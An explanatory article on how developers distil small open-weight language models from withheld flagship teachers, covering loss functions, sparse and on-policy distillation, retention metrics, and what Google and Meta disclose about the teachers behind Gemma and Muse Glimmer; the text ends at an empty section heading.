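# Distilling openly released small models from a withheld flagship teacher

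## What it means to release a student model and keep its teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Several developers of large language models use it to build small models that anyone may download, while keeping the larger teacher for themselves. In August 2026, for example, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes it as distilled from Muse Spark, Meta's flagship (the largest or most capable model in a developer's family). Raschka noted in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that outsiders could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own servers at the time.

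### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Whoever has the weights can run the model without asking anyone and can train it further.

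Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind pre-trained its largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI scored answers to mathematics problems by checking the final result against the known answer.

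A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its weights on each token, so developers quote both its total parameters, which all have to fit in memory, and its active parameters, which determine the computation per token. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta announced in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, because each token passes through one shared "expert" and only one of 128 others. Muse Glimmer is a dense model, so it uses all 30 billion of its parameters on every token. It needs far less memory than Maverick but more computation per token.

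### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict the token that actually came next in the text, which researchers call a hard target. In distillation, the teacher supplies the target, which can take two forms. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can record the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens (a soft target) and train the student to reproduce them. Alternatively, the developer can have the teacher write text and fine-tune the student on it as though a person had written it. That text may include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that some models produce before they answer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) relays a company announcement that Meta trained Muse Glimmer on probabilities during pre-training. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned its small models on reasoning traces.

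The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean of Google. The best predictions came from averaging many networks or from one very large network, but both took too much computation to serve to large numbers of users. So the researchers trained the large system first and then trained a small network to match it. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the strategy. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists several other names for much the same idea, including "model compression" in 2006.

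A distilled student is a new model with its own weights, and it need not have the same shape as its teacher. Quantization, by contrast, keeps an existing model but stores its weights less precisely. Meta's engineers also cut Muse Glimmer's memory needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, largely by quantizing it to four bits per weight, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

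### Three ways to treat the teacher

A developer can release a student model and keep its teacher private. The standard example is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta used to teach the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025. A year later, Behemoth was still unreleased, according to Codersera, a software company's blog. Outsiders can judge such a teacher only by the scores its developer chooses to publish.

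The developer can also sell access to the teacher's answers while keeping its weights private. Google does this with Gemini. It designed the open Gemma models alongside the Gemini family, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does not name Gemma 3's teacher. Customers send text through a programming interface and get text back, so they can compare the teacher and student on the same tests for as long as the developer offers the same version. They cannot retrain the teacher or examine its internal workings, and the developer can filter their requests or close the service.

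The remaining option is to publish the teacher as well. DeepSeek-AI did so with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active, and published several smaller models distilled from R1 at the same time. Anyone with enough hardware can test both the teacher and the students, or use R1 to generate new training text and repeat the distillation with something changed. Because the teacher is already public, the students add less to what people can do, and mostly reduce the computing power needed to do it.

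A model is withheld if its developer keeps the weights, even if the developer sells access to it, so Behemoth and Gemini both count. DeepSeek-R1, Maverick, Gemma 3 and Muse Glimmer are open-weight models. A withheld teacher can later become open-weight, but not the reverse. Two months after Muse Glimmer appeared, Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta gave this version additional safety training because its weights would be public, so it is probably not identical to the model customers had been using. The announcement does not specify which version of Muse Spark taught Muse Glimmer.

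### What may leave with the student

A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, fix faults or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies people download, and it can't take them back. Others can also fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safety protections, as DeepSeek-AI acknowledged in its own release. A developer may therefore decide that its largest model is too risky to publish. But if it trains a small model on the large one's outputs and publishes the small one, some of the capabilities it withheld may become public anyway.

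Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people tend to identify what a network has learned with the values of its weights, and so find it hard to see how the same knowledge could move into a network of a different form. They suggested thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, a developer can keep all of the teacher's weights private and still pass on much of what they do.

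It is unclear how much of a teacher's ability passes to its student. A small model may lack the capacity for what a large one has learned. It may also be able to learn much the same things from public text without a teacher, in which case keeping the teacher's outputs out of its training would have protected very little. Developers already rely on partial answers. Meta set Muse Glimmer's risk levels for cyberattacks and loss of control without separate tests, reasoning that the model is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings.

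Safety is only one reason to withhold a teacher, and developers often state a different one. Meta said in April 2025 that it was not yet releasing Behemoth because the model was still training. A month later, Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a report that engineers had struggled to improve it substantially. A company that sells a model's answers also has a commercial motive for withholding the weights. In all these cases, it matters how much of the teacher's ability reaches the student, but that transfer is not in itself a safety problem if the teacher was withheld only because it was unfinished or commercially valuable.

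### Retention ratio and share of the gap closed

There are two common-sense ways to measure how much of the teacher's performance the student retains. The retention ratio is the student's score divided by the teacher's score on the same test. The share of the gap closed is the student's gain over a third model, the baseline, divided by the teacher's lead over that baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 40, the student 70 and the teacher 80. The retention ratio is 70/80, or about 88%, and the share of the gap closed is 30/40, or 75%.

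Write $b$, $s$ and $t$ for the scores of baseline, student and teacher, $R$ for the retention ratio and $G$ for the share of the gap closed. Then

$$R = \frac{s}{t}, \qquad G = \frac{s-b}{t-b}, \qquad R = \frac{b}{t} + \left(1 - \frac{b}{t}\right)G.$$

The last equation follows from the other two and accounts for most of the difference between them. The term $b/t$ is the baseline's score as a fraction of the teacher's, which is one half in the example. Retention equals that fraction when the student closes none of the gap, and only the rest depends on how much of the gap the student closes. If the baseline had scored 70 instead of 40, retention would still be 88%, but the student would have closed none of the gap.

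In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues used the average of ten speech-recognition networks as the teacher and a single network of the same design as the student. In another, they used a network with 1,200 units in each hidden layer to teach a network with 800 to recognise handwritten digits, with a test set of 10,000 images.

| Test | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Baseline's own retention | Student's retention | Share of gap closed |
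|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40 | 70 | 80 | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| Speech frames classified correctly | 58.9% | 60.8% | 61.1% | 96.4% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Digits classified correctly | 9,854 | 9,926 | 9,933 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91% |

The distilled speech network had a retention ratio of 99.5%, but the network trained without a teacher already had 96.4%. Hinton and colleagues instead reported the share of the gap closed, "more than 80%" of the improvement, and contrasted it with another group's speech model that had closed only 28%. Two results that far apart could look nearly the same if compared only by retention.

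Retention also depends on whether one counts right answers or errors. In the digit experiment, the teacher made 67 errors and the student 74, so the student had 99.9% as many right answers as the teacher and 110% as many errors. The share of the gap closed is 91% by either count, because adding the same constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same constant, doesn't change it.

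The share is unreliable when the teacher's lead is small, because it divides by that lead, and it is undefined when there is no lead. On the speech networks' second test, the percentage of words transcribed wrongly, the baseline scored 10.9% and the teacher and student both scored 10.7%. These scores give a share of 100%, but they are rounded to one decimal place, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 200%.

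Neither measure is enough to establish that the teacher caused the gain. The retention ratio doesn't compare the student with a model trained without a teacher. The share of the gap closed isolates the teacher's effect only if the baseline is the same model, trained in the same way on the same data, without the teacher. The speech baseline comes close to that standard, since it shared the student's design and its 2,000 hours of recordings. The digit baseline is a weaker match because it was trained without regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely, while matching the teacher's soft targets was itself a form of regularisation. The baseline made 72 more errors than the student, and another regulariser might have removed some of them without a teacher.

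With published language models the mismatch is usually much worse. A developer's previous model is the natural baseline, but much changes between generations. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes differences from Gemma 2 in architecture, in the amount and mix of training data and in post-training, and Gemma 2 had already been trained with distillation. Rival models are no better. Meta compares Muse Glimmer's benchmark scores with those of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, two open-weight models of similar size, but a lead over either could come from Muse Spark, from the data or from the reinforcement learning that Meta added at the end.

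DeepSeek-AI had a closer baseline for comparison. It reported that its distilled models surpassed their "original instruction-tuned counterparts", versions of the same small models that had not been trained on R1's traces. But the distilled models had received more training than these baselines, so some of the gain might have come from extra training on reasoning problems, regardless of the source of the solutions.

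## What a teacher's outputs can carry to a student

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from a target. The developer chooses what goes into the target and which text to train on. These choices determine what access the developer needs to the teacher and limit how much the student can learn from each token.

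### The full distribution

Write $P_T(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $x$ after the text $c$, and $P_S(x \mid c)$ for the student's. Google pre-trained two of its three Gemma 2 models to minimise the following loss, which appears in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024):

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{x} P_T(x \mid c)\,\log P_S(x \mid c)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which for Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens. A hard target assigns probability 1 to the actual next token $x^*$ and 0 to every other token, so only one term remains, $L_{\text{hard}} = -\log P_S(x^* \mid c)$.

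Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, "mat", "floor" and "sofa", and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next word in the text is "mat". With natural logarithms, which measure the loss in nats,

$$L_{\text{soft}} = 0.7(0.693) + 0.2(1.204) + 0.1(1.609) \approx 0.89, \qquad L_{\text{hard}} = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.69.$$

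The student is much closer to the soft target than to the hard one, even though its soft loss is larger. About 0.80 of the 0.89 nats of soft loss is the teacher's entropy, its uncertainty about the next word, which no student can remove. The remaining 0.09 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The hard target has zero entropy, so all 0.69 nats of the hard loss count as error.

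For both losses, the derivative with respect to a token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is the student's probability minus the target. Training therefore raises the logit when the student's probability is below the target and lowers it when the probability is above.

| Target | mat | floor | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's distribution | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| "mat" came next | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
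| "floor" came next | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| "sofa" came next | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Each hard target pushes the student strongly towards one word and away from the other two, even if they were nearly as plausible. If the next word were drawn from the teacher's probabilities, the three hard-target rows would occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and their weighted average is the top row. A soft target therefore gives the student in one step the average it would otherwise have to estimate from many samples. Estimating the teacher's 0.7 with a standard error of about five percentage points would take about 84 continuations of the same text, and a long passage rarely occurs that often in a training set.

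The Gemma Team relied on this extra information per token. Developers often use distillation to shorten training, but *Gemma 2* describes training the small models on more than 50 times the number of tokens that theory recommends for their size, to "simulate training beyond the number of available tokens".

Full-distribution distillation requires somebody to run the teacher on the training text and read out its probabilities. The teacher and student also normally need the same vocabulary, since each probability belongs to a particular token. Gemma 2 inherited its vocabulary from Gemini. If the student trains on this loss alone, the token that actually came next has no effect on the target at that position, so where the teacher is confidently wrong, the student learns to be wrong too.

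Some developers also reshape the target by dividing the logits by a temperature. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which gives the less likely words more influence. Hinton and colleagues applied the same temperature to teacher and student. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) says that in language-model pre-training, developers typically apply it only to the teacher's logits when preparing the targets.

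### Storing a small part of the distribution

To run the teacher once and reuse its outputs, a developer has to store them. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage needed for the full distributions at 128 petabytes for one trillion tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary, which works out to one byte per probability.

For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It set the target probability of every other token to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens to add up to one. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the vocabulary has 262,000 entries, so the nonzero targets cover about 0.1% of it at each position.

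The table below gives estimates of the storage needed for a teacher's probabilities over 14 trillion tokens, the number used to train the largest Gemma 3 model. The estimates assume one byte per probability for the full distribution and three bytes per sparse entry, which Anshumann and colleagues used to store a token's identity and a coarse probability. Google has not published a storage figure for Gemma 3.

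| What the developer stores | Entries per position | Total for 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 262,000 | 3,670 petabytes |
| 256 sampled tokens, as in Gemma 3 | 256 | 10.8 petabytes |
| 12 sampled tokens | 12 | 0.5 petabytes |
| Only the token that came next | 1 | 0.04 petabytes |

Storage falls by a factor of about 340, not 1,000, because each sparse entry must also record which token it refers to. Google has used the same approach in its withheld Gemini family. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that the smaller models learn from a "k-sparse" approximation of the teacher's distribution, with only $k$ nonzero entries. This still multiplies storage and the flow of training data by $k$, but the team considered the improvement in quality worth it. The paper's description doesn't give $k$ or the rule for choosing the entries.

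### Why the choice of tokens matters

The obvious way to shrink the distribution is to keep the $k$ most likely tokens. For a single position this is also the most accurate, as Anshumann and colleagues proved. The trouble is that the error is always in the same direction. If the developer keeps the top two words in the example, the rescaled target is 0.78, 0.22 and 0. Each time the student meets this text, the target puts "sofa" at zero and overstates the other two, so more training makes the student more confident in the wrong distribution. Leaving out the rescaling doesn't help. If $K$ is the set of tokens kept, the gradient for token $i$ becomes

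$$\Big(\sum_{j \in K} P_T(j)\Big) P_S(i) - P_T(i),$$

with the last term set to zero for tokens outside $K$. In the example the bracket equals 0.9, and the gradient vanishes at the same 0.78, 0.22 and 0.

Random sampling avoids this if the developer weights the samples correctly. Suppose the developer draws ten words with the teacher's probabilities and gets "mat" six times, "floor" three times and "sofa" once. The target is then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This target is inaccurate, but the errors average out over many draws to give the teacher's distribution, so the expected gradient is the same as with the full distribution.

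Anshumann and colleagues trained a student with 300 million parameters on the outputs of a teacher with 3 billion. Using the teacher's full distribution brought the student's loss on ordinary text to 2.75, and sampling about 12 distinct tokens from it gave the same loss. Keeping only the 12 most likely tokens gave 2.87, which was worse than the 2.81 of a student with no teacher. The top-12 gradient pointed 58 degrees away from the full-distribution gradient, and the sampled gradient only 4 degrees.

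Gemma 3's rule is probably slightly biased, though. The calculation above uses how often each word came up as its target probability, but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* appears to describe keeping the teacher's own probabilities for the sampled tokens and rescaling them. This favours likely tokens twice, once in the draw and once in the weight. If the developer draws two different words from the example this way, the average target is about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.05. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) shows that sampling without correction weights has this problem in general. With 256 tokens the bias should be far smaller than with two, because the sample will usually cover nearly all of the teacher's probability.

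One result in the same paper complicates the case against top-$k$ targets. Ghita and Desai, of NVIDIA, distilled a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion on reasoning traces, keeping only the teacher's 15 most likely tokens out of 151,936 at each position. The student scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.4% for a student trained on the full distribution. The stored targets for about 900 million positions took 116 gigabytes, whereas full distributions at two bytes per score would have needed about 275 terabytes.

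These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Anshumann and colleagues pre-trained their students from scratch on web text, while Ghita and Desai started with a finished model and used text on which the teacher's top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93% of positions. The NVIDIA evaluation also used only the student's most likely token at each step, so errors among unlikely tokens could hardly affect the score. The gap between the student's distribution and the teacher's full distribution did grow. All the distilled students, including the one trained on the full distribution, scored below the Qwen3 model they started from, so the experiment is good evidence about truncation but not about the value of distillation.

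Aggressive truncation can also drop a rare but essential token. Early Qwen3 students often failed to end their reasoning and move on to an answer, so Ghita and Desai always included the two markers that open and close the reasoning. With a pair of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, keeping the top 131 tokens worked, but students trained on the top 26 or 13 never produced the closing marker.

Another 2026 method keeps the full target but makes the gradient sparse. In the three-word example, the full gradient is −0.2 for "mat" and +0.1 for each of the others. *Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) would assign −0.2 to "mat" and +0.2 to either "floor" or "sofa", chosen at random with equal probability, so the gradient is right on average. With eight such pairs per token, the students' average benchmark scores were within 0.2 points of those from full distillation, and training took 10% to 16%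 less time. The method saves computation in the student's output layer rather than storage. The 2025 and 2026 results suggest that a student needs only a tiny part of the teacher's distribution at each position, if the developer chooses that part with some care.

### Mixing soft and hard targets

A developer can also combine the teacher's distribution with the token that actually came next. The general form is

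$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{soft}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{hard}},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Because both losses are linear in the target, this is the same as training on a blended target. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the three-word example has a target of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 and a loss of about 0.79. The actual text then has some say again, and can correct the teacher where it is wrong.

If $\alpha$ changes during training, it becomes a function of the training step, $\alpha(t)$. Meta said its Llama 4 loss "dynamically weights the soft and hard targets through training", but published no formula. It did not disclose whether the weight followed a fixed schedule or responded to a measured quantity, or whether the teacher's share rose or fell. The equation above is the generic form, and Meta's may differ.

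Varying the weight may help. Yuan and colleagues, at Baidu, point out that the two losses can conflict. If the actual next token is missing from a top-$k$ target, the hard loss raises its probability while the soft loss lowers it. They continued training the same model on the same 100 billion tokens, once with each loss. Hard targets gave better results on difficult mathematics and reasoning, and soft targets on some tests of common sense and reading. Using hard targets for mathematics and code and soft targets for everything else gave better aggregate results than either loss alone. Choosing the target for each token, based on the teacher's uncertainty or the probability it assigned to the actual token, did not work as well.

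The best fixed weight is less clear. When Anshumann and colleagues raised the hard target's share from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1 and changed nothing else, their students closed 98%, 95%, 111% and 101% of the gap between training without a teacher and full distillation. These results are too irregular to justify recommending a particular value.

### Codistillation and the cost of running the teacher

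Producing soft targets requires running the teacher on the student's training text, which takes a lot of compute when the teacher is large. A common rule of thumb is that producing predictions takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Llama 4 Behemoth, the teacher, has 288 billion active parameters, and Maverick, the student, has 17 billion. By that rule, computing Behemoth's predictions for a token takes about 576 billion operations, more than five times the roughly 102 billion needed to train Maverick on it.

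In codistillation, the developer collects the student's targets while the teacher is still training. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and continues with a backward pass, which computes how to change the teacher's weights. The developer can use the probabilities from the forward pass as the student's targets without running the teacher again. Meta reported covering most of Maverick's training data this way. It had to run Behemoth separately on data that it added only to the student's training.

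With stored targets, the developer does one extra run of the finished teacher and can then train any number of students from the results. In the NVIDIA experiment, reading targets from storage shortened each training step by 38%, not counting the run that produced them. But the student has to see the same preceding text as the teacher did, or the stored probabilities will be for a different context. Anshumann and colleagues had this problem when they shuffled the documents in one order for the teacher and in another for the student.

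A codistilled student may receive worse targets, because a half-trained teacher makes worse predictions than a finished one. A sensible response would be to rely mainly on hard targets early on and give the teacher more weight as it improves. This might be why Meta varied the weights, but it has not given its reasons. Codistillation could also have an advantage, because the teacher is already learning from most of the student's data. Anshumann and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher barely helped a student on an unfamiliar set of web pages until they trained the teacher on those pages too.

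### Text written by the teacher

All the methods so far need the teacher's probabilities. Fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers doesn't, and it uses the ordinary hard loss. If the teacher answers question $q$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_S(y_n \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}), \qquad y \sim P_T(\cdot \mid q),$$

where the last part means that the teacher wrote $y$. This is how DeepSeek-AI trained its small models on R1's reasoning traces. Nobody needs to see a logit. The two models don't need the same vocabulary either, because the developer can split the finished text into whatever tokens the student uses.

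Each token the teacher writes is one sample from its distribution. In the example, the teacher would write "mat" 70% of the time, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%. Averaged over those outcomes, the student's hard loss is 0.89, the same as its soft loss. With enough text, the hard loss therefore trains the student toward the same result as the soft loss, but the signal is much noisier.

Teacher-written text can give the student material that is rare on the public web. Soft targets on web pages describe how the teacher would continue sentences that other people wrote, whereas a reasoning trace shows how the teacher broke up a problem, what it tried and where it checked its work. The developer can also have the teacher attempt each problem several times and keep only the correct solutions, so that the student learns from better answers than the teacher typically gives.

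A student can also learn the teacher's habits from its text. Google fine-tuned Gemma 2 on responses that mostly came from a larger model, and filtered out unsafe outputs, duplicates and what the *Gemma 2* report calls "mistaken self-identification data". Without that last filter, a student could learn to identify itself as a different model.

### Teachers that score the student's own text

A student trained on fixed text learns to predict each token from text written by a person or the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something unlike anything in its training data. It then has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without doing so, and a 0.03% chance of getting through 8,000. After the first such token, it is continuing a kind of text it never trained on, so further mistakes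 become more likely.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, borrowed a remedy from robotics. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and the student trains to match them:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(P_T(\cdot \mid q, y_{<n})\,\big\|\,P_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

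Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over questions and then over the student's answers, $y_{<n}$ is everything the student wrote before token $n$, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ, such as the KL divergence. The important change is that $y$ now comes from the student. If the student makes an arithmetic mistake in its second line, the teacher's probabilities for the third line show how to continue from there, perhaps by going back to correct it. A fixed set of good solutions would not include such an example. As the student improves, its answers change and the teacher scores the new ones.

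Training a student on its own text is useful only if the student already writes reasonably well, so Agarwal and colleagues began with students that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Their method can also mix sources, taking a fraction $\lambda$ of the training text from the student and the rest from a fixed set. In their tests, students trained entirely on their own text generally improved more than those trained on fixed text.

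The choice of $D$ matters when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere. The usual forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P_T \| P_S)$, heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to text that is likely under the teacher. A small student trained this way spreads its probability widely and may produce text the teacher would almost never write. Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(P_S \| P_T)$, penalises the student for giving probability to text that is unlikely under the teacher, so the student concentrates on a few safe continuations and its answers become less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

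Many current systems use a cheaper version based on the reverse divergence. Instead of comparing whole distributions, the developer looks only at the token $y_n$ that the student wrote and computes

$$r_n = \log P_T(y_n \mid q, y_{<n}) - \log P_S(y_n \mid q, y_{<n}).$$

Training makes a token more likely if its $r$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the three-word example, $r$ is +0.34 if the student wrote "mat", −0.41 for "floor" and −0.69 for "sofa". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, these average to −0.09, which is the negative of the reverse divergence. This resembles reinforcement learning, except that the student gets a score for every token instead of one for the whole answer.

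A large score does not necessarily mark an important token. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,192 answers to mathematics problems by a small Qwen3 student. The average size of $r$ was 1.23 on style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, and 0.35 on numbers, operators and other mathematical tokens. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they still accounted for more of the total, but a good deal of the training went into making the student sound like its teacher. Using the teacher only for the direction of each update, and setting the update's size from what the student had learned in its own earlier training, raised scores on mathematics tests by 8 to 10 percentage points over the standard method.

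On-policy distillation has spread well beyond its original use. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers versions with several teachers, with a model as its own teacher, and for agents that act over many steps. Song and Zheng consider it an open question when a teacher's guidance stays reliable as the student changes. That guidance may be of little use on text the teacher would never generate.

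### What access each signal needs

| Signal | What the developer needs from the teacher | Shared vocabulary | Teacher's information per token | Reusable for other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | All probabilities on chosen text | Yes | One number for every token in the vocabulary | Yes, but storage is usually impractical |
| Sparse distribution | Some probabilities on chosen text | Yes | About 10 to 300 numbers | Yes |
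| Teacher-written text | Text only | No | One sampled token | Yes |
| On-policy, full distribution | All probabilities on the student's text | Yes | One number for every token in the vocabulary | No |
| On-policy, single token | Probability of each token the student wrote | Usually | One number | No |

A mixed loss requires the same access to the teacher as its soft-target term. Codistillation requires more, since the developer must collect outputs from the teacher's training run.

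A company that holds a withheld teacher's weights can use any of these signals, alone or together. For Gemma 2, Google pre-trained the small models on the teacher's full distributions, then fine-tuned them on teacher-written responses and had the teacher score the students' own text. Outsiders who buy access usually get only text, unless the service also returns probabilities. They can still train on that text, and Fang and colleagues mention a form of on-policy distillation that doesn't need the teacher's probabilities because it trains another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. But these outsiders have to learn about the teacher one sampled token at a time, and each sample costs money. The developer may therefore be able to pass on more to its own student than an outsider's copy has captured.

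## What developers disclose about the teachers behind their open models

Developers often announce that they distilled a small model but don't name its teacher. Some name the teacher but not the version, or describe the method for only one of two students released on the same day. Without these details, outsiders can't tell which of a withheld model's abilities the student could have learned.

### Gemma's unnamed teachers

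Google published Gemma 2 in 2024 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It pre-trained the 27B model on 13 trillion tokens without a teacher, and the two smaller models on a teacher's probabilities. The *Gemma 2* paper describes this teacher only as "a large language model". The best clue to its identity is a side experiment that distilled a 7B model into a 2B one, for which the Gemma Team chose the 7B teacher "to keep a ratio similar to our target distillation from 27B to 9B".

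The published 27B model is the likeliest teacher for the 9B model and a plausible one for the 2B model, but the team confirmed neither. If it did teach the 9B model, that model had no withheld teacher during pre-training. One reason for doubt is a second experiment, in which the team distilled a 7B teacher into students with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters to simulate the gap between its "final teacher and student sizes". That teacher was 7 to 35 times as large as its students. A 27B teacher would be within that range for the 2B model, at about ten times its size, but below it for the 9B model, at only three times its size.

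Google also did not name the larger model that generated most of Gemma 2's fine-tuning responses. If Google used these responses for all three sizes, the 27B model had a teacher during fine-tuning, from outside the published Gemma family. Google's description of the 27B model as "trained from scratch" would then apply only to pre-training. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Google scored answers with a reward model about ten times as large as the model being trained, which implies a reward model of about 270 billion parameters for the 27B model. Such scores can transfer some of a large model's ability to judge answers, but this isn't distillation, because the student doesn't train on the large model's own text or probabilities.

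In 2025, Google used distillation to pre-train all four sizes of Gemma 3, including the 27B model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the sampling rule for the teacher's probabilities but not the teacher's name or size. For post-training, it mentions "a large IT teacher" (IT means instruction-tuned). Google's developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3*, describes this step as distillation "from a larger instruct model" into the pre-trained Gemma 3 models. If that includes the 27B model, the teacher had more than 27 billion parameters and was not a Gemma model.

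Google identifies the teacher only for the quantized versions of Gemma 3. The team trained each one for about 5,000 steps on the probabilities of the full-precision Gemma 3 model, so both teacher and student are public.

Google launched Gemma 4 in April 2026 and released its technical report later. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) never mentions distillation. It describes pre-training and post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's, and its reference list omits the distillation papers that the Gemma Team had cited a year earlier. Since every Gemma 3 model was distilled from a teacher, the most natural assumption is that Gemma 4 was too, though Google may have changed this part of the recipe.

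Two other details in the report are suggestive but inconclusive. The team writes that it trained the 12B model "from scratch". In *Gemma 2* that phrase meant training without a teacher, but here the team uses it to describe a new design that handles images and sound without separate encoders, so it may only mean that the team started with fresh weights. Gemma 4 can also write a reasoning trace before it answers, which Google calls the significant difference from Gemma 3's post-training. Google hasn't disclosed whether it taught this with reinforcement learning, with traces from a Gemini model, or with both.

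### "The same research and technology"

Google's publicity links each Gemma generation to a Gemini generation. Its launch announcement for Gemma 3, *Introducing Gemma 3*, describes the models as "built from the same research and technology that powers our Gemini 2.0 models". Google used almost the same wording to link Gemma 4 to Gemini 3, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license* (2026). The headline of Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* describes the models as "built off of Gemini 3", but the article itself mentions only "some of the same technology and research".

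In that sentence, Google doesn't claim to have made Gemma 4 from Gemini 3's weights or outputs, although the headline could easily give that impression. Shared technology could mean the same architecture, data filters or software. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives one example, a system that lets training continue on fewer chips when some fail. For this system and for the tokenizer, the team cites the Gemini 2.5 paper, not Gemini 3.

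### What a shared tokenizer shows

A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Gemma 2 uses the same tokenizer as the original Gemini, Gemma 3 the same one as Gemini 2.0, and Gemma 4 the same one as Gemini 2.5. A teacher model assigns each probability to a particular token, so sharing a tokenizer makes it easy for Google to train Gemma on Gemini's probabilities.

Sharing a tokenizer with Gemini does not prove that a Gemma model had a Gemini teacher. Gemma 2 27B also uses Gemini's tokenizer, and Google pre-trained that model without a teacher. Google had other reasons to reuse the tokenizer. For example, the Gemma Team notes that Gemini 2.0's tokenizer is more balanced for languages other than English. If Google would have chosen the same tokenizer with or without a Gemini teacher, outsiders can infer almost nothing from that choice about whether it used one.

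The tokenizer is more useful for ruling teachers out. Gemma 3's vocabulary is larger than Gemma 2's, so Google could not have trained Gemma 3 directly on the probabilities of Gemma 2 27B, the largest Gemma model then available. Most models from other companies would pose the same problem. The pre-training teacher for Gemma 3 27B was therefore almost certainly an unpublished Google model with the new tokenizer. A Gemini 2.0 model is the best candidate, since Google had already built that family with the same tokenizer. But Google could also have trained a separate teacher for this purpose and never sold access to it.

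### Open models with a named Gemini teacher

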